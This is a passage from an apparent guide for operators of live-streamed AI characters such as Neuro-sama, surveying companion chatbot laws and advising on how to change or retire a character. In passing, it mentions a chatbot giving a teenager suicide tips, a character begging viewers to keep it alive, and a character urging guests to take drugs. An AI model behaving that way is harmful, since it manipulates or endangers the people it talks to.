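California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts customer service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can talk only about the game. The video game exemption wouldn't cover Neuro-sama, which plays games but isn't a feature of one and will discuss almost anything.

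If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't one. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis line. Operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

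Operators' duties toward minors will soon change under SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of a companion chatbot but adds many duties (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot generally can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings.

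Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, flattering the child excessively or asking for gifts "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A character that begs viewers to keep it alive during a subathon comes close to breaking the rule on gifts. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

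Most of these duties start on July 1, 2027, but the same law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and the deletion has no delayed start. California laws usually take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the requirement to send break reminders seems to lapse for six months before anything replaces it. Operators should keep sending the reminders during that gap.

### New York

New York's first law, Article 47, has been in force since November 5, 2025. The New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering a user to personalize the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition is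 slightly broader because it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions.

Article 47 requires the operator to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The operator must also tell every user, adults included, that they are not communicating with a human. The law requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours as the interaction continues. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

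Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law, Article 48, on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" in writing or sound, even if the system doesn't remember anyone or simulate a relationship. The law exempts customer service, research assistance and internal business systems, but not entertainment.

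Article 48 lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. Several are ordinary behavior for a live AI character, including suggesting that it is a fictional character with human emotions, giving personal opinions, flattering the user and using personal information from an earlier session. A character could break the rule on human emotions by telling a 15-year-old that it is afraid of something.

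An operator must check that a person isn't a minor before providing any of the twelve features to them in New York, so it can't avoid the law by not asking how old viewers are. A viewer's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. The operator must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the viewer anonymous.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the operator's profits. A court can also order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If the operator trained its character on that data, the order could end the character even if the fine was small.

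### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. A provider is roughly anyone who develops a system and puts it into use under their own name, which could include an individual programmer. Article 50 doesn't require age checks, breaks or a self-harm protocol.

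The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI doesn't apply when this is "obvious". An operator shouldn't rely on this exception, because a newcomer who is familiar with VTubers will probably assume that a cartoon avatar has a human performer.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. For systems on the market before August 2, providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Software has to be able to detect the mark, so a visible label doesn't satisfy this requirement.

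Article 50's separate rules for deepfakes are more relevant to a copy of a living person, such as the AI double that N3on advertised, than to an invented character. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. The Commission approved guidelines on the article in July 2026, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the text means.

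### China and Australia

Chinese rules matter for any character that streams on Bilibili. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. That description isn't limited to private conversations, so it could cover a character performing for a live audience. Under the draft, users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human would take over when a user mentioned suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. The regulator published the draft for consultation, so an operator needs current Chinese legal advice rather than relying on it.

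Australia focuses on harmful content. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, partly through age checks. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. In October 2025 the country's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, asking how they protected children. One was Chub AI, the site where Graphika found most of the sexualized child characters.

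### A worked example

Suppose a character streams three nights a week to 5,000 people, some of them in California, New York and the EU. Its software keeps notes on 200 regular viewers, and the character also answers fans on social media, sometimes in private messages. No court seems to have decided a case like this, so the table gives the most natural reading of each definition.

| What the character does | California's SB 243 | New York's Article 47 | New York's Article 48 | EU's Article 50 |
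|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers public chat and stores nothing about viewers | Unclear | No | Probably covered | Covered |
| Also remembers regular viewers | Probably covered | Probably not | Probably covered | Covered |
| Also answers fans publicly on social media | Probably covered | Possibly, if exchanges become personal | Covered | Covered |
| Also exchanges private messages | Covered | Covered, if it asks about feelings unprompted | Covered | Covered |

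Memory matters most under California's SB 243, which covers chatbots based on what they are capable of. Bass, Berry & Sims explain that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless an exemption applies, so "It's a comedy show" is a weak defense. If the character stores nothing, the operator can argue that it meets each viewer afresh and can't sustain a relationship with any of them. That argument fails for the 200 regulars. Viewers may still feel a lasting bond with a character that doesn't remember them, but it is uncertain whether a court would count this as a relationship that the system sustains.

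Private messages matter most under Article 47. The notes meet the memory requirement, and the character could easily ask a regular whether they are sad tonight. It answers only about 1% of chat messages, so it can hardly keep up a dialogue about someone's personal life there, but in private messages that dialogue could continue for weeks. An operator who turned off either the memory or the private messages would probably fall outside Article 47.

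Neither change would help much with Article 48. The operator could argue that a viewer isn't a "user", or that an occasional answer isn't an "ongoing" response. Such arguments are reasonable for a viewer who watches silently, but much weaker for one who asks a question and gets a reply.

It is also unclear who counts as the operator under SB 243. The law applies to anyone who provides a platform that lets people engage with companion chatbots. Read literally, that could include Twitch as well as the person who runs the character.

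### Following the rules during a show

Disclosure is the easiest duty to meet. A permanent caption reading "This character is an AI, not a human" should cover the notice requirements in New York, California and the EU more reliably than an announcement every three hours, because viewers join at different times. If the caption is built into the video image, it will also appear in most clips. The character's social media profiles and the start of each private conversation need the same notice.

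The self-harm protocol needs more work because it should cover every message viewers send, including those the character doesn't answer. Article 47 refers to thoughts that a user expresses to the AI companion, and a viewer whose message the software skips has still expressed them. At the rate that Ye and colleagues logged for Neuro-sama, a three-hour show receives about 80,000 messages. If eight of these express suicidal thoughts, a program that catches seven of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce about 87 alerts. Only 8% of the alerts would be correct, but sending someone a crisis line's number unnecessarily does little harm. The software can therefore send the number privately and automatically to each flagged viewer while a moderator reads the flagged messages.

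Viewers' ages pose the hardest problem. Twitch doesn't tell a channel's owner how old each viewer is, so the operator of a public show usually doesn't know which viewers are minors. But when Neuro-sama asked viewers for their birthdays, any 14-year-old who answered with a full date of birth gave the operator information that could trigger SB 243's duties toward known minors.

One way to prepare for Article 48 would be to let everyone watch but have the character answer only viewers who have passed an age check on a separate website. This could work for a large channel. If 5% of Neuro-sama's chat came from verified adults, the character would still have almost four messages to choose from every ten seconds. At the same share, a small channel with ten messages a minute would get one usable message every two minutes, too few to sustain a conversation. The method also depends on silent viewers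 not counting as users.

### Rules of the streaming platforms

The platforms' age limits apply to the account holder, so presenting a character as 14 doesn't break them. Twitch requires users to be at least 13. In July 2025, YouTube raised the minimum age from 13 to 16 for streaming live without an adult. Chinese law bars children under 16 from hosting streams, and since 2022 the government has told platforms such as Bilibili not to let minors send paid gifts. Neuro-sama's operator therefore faces stricter rules on payments from young viewers in China than on Twitch.

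Labeling rules also differ between platforms and countries. YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic synthetic content but exempts obvious animation, so a cartoon character may not need a label, while a convincing double of a real streamer does. China has required both visible labels and embedded marks on AI-generated content since September 2025.

Twitch allows AI streamers but holds the channel responsible for what they say. It suspended Neuro-sama and *Nothing, Forever* even though language models had written the offending lines. Operators should assume that none of these sites will excuse a violation because an AI wrote the words.

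Young viewers may also find it harder to discover such shows. Lecher reports that another California law signed in September 2026 requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. Most fans surveyed by Ye and colleagues found Neuro-sama through a platform's recommendations, so limits on how clips reach people could affect the age of its audience more than anything the operator does.

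### Enforcement so far

No public case seems to have been reported under either state's companion chatbot law, although New York's attorney general, Letitia James, promised in 2025 to hold companies accountable for "unsafe AI products" (WSHU, 2025). States have instead relied on older consumer protection laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. An operator whose system falls outside every definition of a companion chatbot could still face such a lawsuit.

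Several states also investigated the chatbot site Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. They found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company then planned to auction its platform and its users' private chats on December 1, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. A live character's notes on its regular viewers could also attract buyers, so operators have good reason to keep few notes and delete them early.

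### Whether these laws should cover broadcasts

The best argument for covering broadcasts is that a general exemption would be easy to exploit. A company could move its private companion into a public channel with six viewers, all of whom the character remembers, and claim to be running a show. Those viewers would have nearly the same relationship with the character but none of the protections. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting Article 48, objects to chatbots that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement, and live characters use both. A child who writes about suicide in a stream's chat also needs help as much as one who writes to a private chatbot.

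Some of the rules, however, make little sense for a broadcast. Adam's Law assumes that an operator can end one child's session after an hour, but a streamer can't end the show for one viewer. Article 48's ban on fictional characters with human emotions would be absurd for a television cartoon. The ban is easier to justify when a character speaks to a child personally, but on a stream, the character's reply to one child also reaches thousands of other viewers.

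These laws also raise free speech questions. An operator who invents a character and writes its persona can reasonably compare this to writing fiction. American courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects words that a language model generates. In May 2025, a federal judge in the lawsuit over the child's suicide declined, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Article 48 may well face a legal challenge because it also restricts opinions and flattery, which people have a right to express.

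Business groups object to the law's breadth. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State argued it would "effectively ban minors" from essential online tools. Newsom had a similar concern when he vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025, according to Newsday. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", which matters for comedy because it depends on that kind of responsiveness.

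Small creators have the strongest complaint. Until 2032, Adam's Law excuses companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits, but they still have to assess risks and either check ages or treat everyone as a child. Article 48 has no exception for small operators. A hobbyist may block young viewers or give up where a company with lawyers would carry on.

A fairer rule would attach each duty to the feature that creates the risk. Every character that answers the public should carry an AI label and refer people in crisis to help, since both take little effort and are useful even on a tiny channel. Age checks and limits on memory should apply when a character keeps notes on individuals or talks to them privately. This would cover companions presented as shows without treating every comic stream as a companion. New York's attorney general could use the power to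 issue rules under Article 48 to clarify whether a person who only watches a stream is a user.

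## Changing, pausing or ending the character

An operator may have to change or stop a character because a law, a platform or a model supplier requires it, or because the character has a habit that hurts people. Fans may take even a sensible change badly. One commenter in Hu and Freeman's sample wrote of Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro that if Vedal made big changes, "they may just destroy their personalities, like a lobotomy." The commenter feared that the characters would look and sound the same but no longer be themselves.

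### Why a change can feel like a death

When a human VTuber gets a new avatar, viewers know that the same person is still talking. A live AI character has only its manner, memories and voice to show that it is still the same. Viewers reported that this problem came up in Neuro-sama's own dialogue: "What if I'm not the same Neuro (after restart)?"

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person, which found that changes in morality or personality mattered more than changes in memory. This makes harmful habits hard to remove. If an operator trains a character to stop being cruel, fans may think it has become someone else, even if it keeps all its memories.

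Hu and Freeman found that creators usually avoid the problem by making small repairs, such as adding a mute control, that don't change the underlying behavior. That is reasonable for a minor fault. If an operator has to remove a serious fault, such as urging guests to take drugs, they can still define it narrowly, so that the character stops endangering guests but keeps teasing them.

### What happened when companies changed a chatbot

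The best-studied case is Replika, a companion chatbot. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, and companions that used to join in began replying, "let's change the subject."

De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of that rise came from people posting more in general, but the share of posts that were negative also grew, from 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labeled as sad, and in 40 of them the writer was sad about losing their Replika altogether.

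The team also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. The users' expected mourning was 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. These were devoted users, recruited through Replika's official groups with the chief executive's help, and about half regarded the chatbot as a romantic partner. A typical stream viewer would probably expect to mourn a character much less.

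Two experiments by the same team are more useful for planning a change. In the first, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. If it made their companion cold, the average mourning score was 51, but the company's offer to let them go back to the old version lowered it to 39. If the companion stayed the same, the same offer raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

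In the second experiment, 302 users imagined improvements to the companion. Better language skills raised mourning only slightly, from 14 to 21, but it reached 40 when the companion could also talk with thousands of other people and be in love with hundreds of them. Viewers of a live character already share it with thousands, so this discovery can't upset them. Still, the result suggests that an operator should ask how an upgrade affects the character's relationships, as well as whether it makes the character work better.

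People can also grieve for a general-purpose assistant, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named their assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments in Japanese, including one from a user who "cried all morning".

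Lai also found that people who felt forced into the change were more likely to demand rights. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% contained such demands, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but users still protested. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted to keep the model. Only about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Wu collected posts with the protest's hashtag, so they don't show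 how many ChatGPT users objected to the retirement. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked its sorting of the demands against a human's.

OpenAI had the same difficulty that Vedal's fans describe. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5, but people may have missed the warmth that encouraged that reliance. Users may also be wrong about what has changed. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, concluded that empathy was not what had changed. An operator who hears that a character has "lost its soul" should take the complaint seriously but test what is different before trying to fix it.

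*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Two of its terms also apply to viewers of a streamed character. "Ambiguous loss" is grief without a clear ending, as when a companion still answers but no longer seems to be the same one. "Disenfranchised grief" is grief that other people don't take seriously. The review doesn't establish how common these reactions are, and its studies concern companions rather than performers.

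### How VTuber agencies end a character

Research on human VTubers applies more closely to live shows. More than 600 VTubers are known to have retired. The industry calls an amicable departure a graduation. The agency announces it in advance, and the performer normally holds a farewell stream. In a termination, the agency ends the contract immediately, usually with no goodbye.

*Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (Lee, Wang and Lu, 2025) compares a planned departure, called a graduation, with a termination, using 13,655 Reddit posts and comments from almost three years. Kiryu Coco, a character from the agency hololive, graduated on July 1, 2021, after about three weeks' notice, and around half a million people watched the farewell live. Hololive terminated Uruha Rushia, another of its characters, on February 24, 2022. She had no farewell stream, and her videos were later taken off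 public view. Some fans counted down the last 24 hours and stayed on the channel page to watch the videos disappear.

Coco's fans reacted with much less anger. The odds that a post about her expressed disapproval were about a tenth of the odds for Rushia, and the odds of confusion were about a third. The result for sadness is less clear, because Lee and colleagues write that Coco's fans were less sad, but their odds ratio of 1.36 means that posts about her were more likely to express sadness. A good farewell may therefore prevent shock and resentment without making people less sad. The two cases also differed in other ways, including the agency's accusation that Rushia had broken her contract.

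Fans of both characters coped by making art, talking to one another and rewatching old streams, which is a good reason to keep the archive public. They also wanted merchandise to remember the character by, and some regretted not having spent more on paid messages or memberships. An agency can therefore make a lot of money from a farewell, at a time when fans are poorly placed to judge what they can afford.

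Agencies normally own a character's name and avatar, but they rarely give a retired character to a new performer. The replacement would lack the history that viewers and the original performer built together over hundreds of hours of streams. Many fans prefer to follow the original performer to a new character, which they call a "reincarnation". Concern for Rushia's performer faded partly because fans could see that she was doing well in her next role. Fans of an AI character don't get this reassurance when it ends, because there is no performer to reappear in another role.

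### The Kizuna AI case

Kizuna AI debuted in November 2016 and popularized the VTuber format. The character claimed to be an artificial intelligence, though a human performer supplied her voice. In 2019 her company, Activ8, began releasing videos in which several Kizuna AIs, voiced by different performers, appeared together. This fit the story, because software can be copied, but many fans objected. They had grown fond of the original performer's voice and humor and feared the company was replacing her.

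In April 2020 Activ8 moved the character to a new company devoted to her. The voice actress Nozomi Kasuga revealed that she was the original performer and became an adviser to the new company. Her appointment suggests that the business considered her important to the character's future.

In December 2021 Kizuna AI announced a farewell concert for the following February, after which she would go on an "indefinite hiatus". A spin-off character took her place, and an animated television series based on Kizuna AI ran in 2023. She returned on February 26, 2025, with a new single and planned to concentrate on music.

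Lee and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Mou and colleagues, which compared how Bilibili viewers reacted to Kizuna AI's hiatus and to the deaths of two video creators and two celebrities. Kizuna AI's viewers used phrases such as "come back" and "good night", while mourners of the human celebrities wrote "death" and "forever". Viewers of the farewell concert commented both to say goodbye and to enjoy the show.

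The hiatus seems to have been easier to accept than the multiple voices, even though it took the character away completely. Viewers got more than two months' notice and a last performance, and no substitute pretended to be the original. But because the hiatus was indefinite, they had neither a return date nor a clear ending. Nobody measured how individual fans felt during those three years, so it is unknown whether hoping for a return comforted them or made it harder to move on.

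### What a model makes possible

An operator can run a live AI character for as long as the computers, suppliers and money last, because a language model doesn't get tired, sick or old as a human performer does. This spares fans a farewell, but it also removes the usual reason to plan one. An operator who has lost interest could leave the character running with little supervision because it still earns money.

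An operator who has the model's files can also pause the character and bring back exactly the same version years later. Kizuna AI's voice actor, Kasuga, was by contrast three years older when the character returned. An exact copy might still disappoint viewers, because they would have changed in the meantime.

Operators can also easily copy a character. Fans accepted one clone, Evil Neuro, as a separate character, but they would find it harder to accept two copies that both claimed to be Neuro-sama. After a week of separate shows, the copies would have different memories, and viewers would argue about which was real. Kizuna AI's experience in 2019 suggests that operators should give each copy its own name from the start.

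Finally, the operator can sell the character without changing its manner or voice. A buyer would also get the audience's trust and could use it to market products. Fans who see Vedal as half of the show might leave, but newcomers who know only the clips might never notice. A change of owner therefore needs an announcement even if nothing on screen looks different.

### A procedure for a planned change

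No study has tested a procedure for changing a live AI character. These steps combine the findings above with common sense.

1. **Decide what must go and what must stay.** The operator writes down both before touching the software, then changes one thing at a time. If the model, voice and avatar all change on the same night, nobody can tell which one upset people.
2. **Run the old and new versions side by side.** Both versions answer the same recorded chat. The monthly drift check can score the answers, and a blind comparison can show whether fans notice a difference.
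3. **Tell viewers at least two weeks ahead.** The operator, not the character, says what will change, why and when. If the old version hurt someone, the announcement should admit it.
4. **Keep money out of it.** There should be no subathon, hype train or limited-edition merchandise between the announcement and a week after the change. Keepsakes can go on sale later, without a deadline.
5. **Set a trial period.** The operator says how long it will last and what would justify going back. The old version shouldn't return if it was harmful.
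6. **Give upset viewers somewhere to go.** Moderators open one thread for complaints and memories, and watch it for people in distress.

For the blind comparison in the second step, suppose that regular viewers read 200 pairs of answers and pick the one that sounds more like the character. If they can't tell the difference, they should choose the old version about 100 times. The standard error is:

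√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

If viewers choose the old version in 116 of 200 choices, or 58%, the result is more than two standard errors above chance, so they have probably noticed a difference. The evidence is weaker if only 20 people made those choices, because one person's answers tend to be similar. A noticeable difference isn't a reason to cancel the update, since viewers should notice when a bad habit is removed. The operator should also ask which answers viewers prefer.

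The character shouldn't turn its own replacement into a performance. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. A live character could make such a eulogy much funnier, but some viewers would hear someone they love being made to joke about dying.

A stream can't copy Replika's remedy of letting each user choose a version, because everyone watches the same character. If the old version is safe, occasionally bringing it back for a show might satisfy some fans. Lai recommends archives and optional access to old models for similar reasons. Gradual changes may need less ceremony, since Neuro-sama's fans often see upgrades as the character growing up.

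### A procedure for a forced stop

A show can also end without warning. The platform may ban it, the supplier may withdraw the model, or the operator may fall ill or go bankrupt. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* lists bankruptcy and legal trouble among the reasons people suddenly lose a chatbot. The operator should therefore write a short statement in advance and give it to the deputy, who can fill in the details and post it within a few hours.

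The statement should say whether the character might return and when to expect more news. If it won't return, the deputy should say so plainly. "We're exploring our options" can keep people waiting for months, even though it may sound kinder. An operator should also avoid euphemisms, as some hololive fans suspected that "graduation" was a polite word for dismissal.

The deputy then cancels recurring payments where the platform allows it and explains how to get refunds. Posts mentioning refunds in the Replika forums rose from 3 to 321 after the 2023 update. The public recordings should stay up unless they are harmful or illegal. If they have to come down, fans need more than a day's notice to say goodbye.

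If the model is unavailable or unsafe, the operator and regular guests can still hold a farewell show without it, showing old clips and answering questions. They shouldn't use an untested model to imitate the character for a last show. A bad imitation could become what viewers remember, and even a convincing one would make them wonder why the show had to end.

Most sad viewers won't need treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes distress as an expected response to the sudden loss of an AI support, but warns of more extreme risks in rare cases, such as people with delusional attachments. Moderators can tell most viewers that their sadness makes sense, but they need the crisis plan ready for the rare severe cases. After Replika's update, Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, and Lee and colleagues found a few posts about Coco and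 Rushia that hinted at self-harm.

Staff should never mock people who mourn a character. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to people treating the model's users as addicted or deluded, or dismissing their protest as fake.

Moderators may need to close a busy forum for a few hours. The Hololive forum did this after both announcements, and most fans approved, though some thought the closure lasted too long. A single thread for tributes lets people grieve together without crowding out other posts.

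### Who holds the persona, the voice and the memories

The operator should settle these questions in writing before the first show, while nobody is upset and no buyer is waiting.

| Material | Who should hold it during the show | What should happen at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instructions and training data | The operator, with a backup that the deputy can open | Offline storage, with written rules on who may restart the character |
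| The model | The operator, if its files can be downloaded; otherwise the supplier | The last approved version goes into storage, if the license allows it |
| The voice | The operator, under a license that covers the character by name | No new recordings; a person whose voice it copies can refuse any later use |
| Notes about viewers | The operator alone, with as few copies as possible | Deletion, including backups, before any sale |
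| Recordings of the shows | The operator and the platform | Public access, except for harmful material |

The notes about viewers need the strictest rule. A fan who told the character about a divorce was talking to a show they knew, and a future owner has no claim to that information. The operator can delete these notes and keep the character's own history, such as its jokes and past events. A buyer may still object, because the character will seem to have lost its memory of viewers. Deleting the notes is much easier if the software has stored them separately from the character's history from the beginning.

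The voice can be a weak point even if the operator owns everything else. Neuro-sama uses a stock Microsoft voice, which another person could closely imitate and Microsoft could withdraw. An operator who records a human voice instead has more control over the sound but owes the speaker a say in what happens after the show ends.

Fans may also rebuild the character. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that users who lost a companion have used exported chat histories and instructions they wrote to re-create it on another service. Fans of a streaming character wouldn't need private files, because thousands of hours of its speech are public. The final announcement should say whether the operator permits such copies and that none is official. For a character presented as a child, the operator should refuse permission, since nobody would supervise what the copies say.
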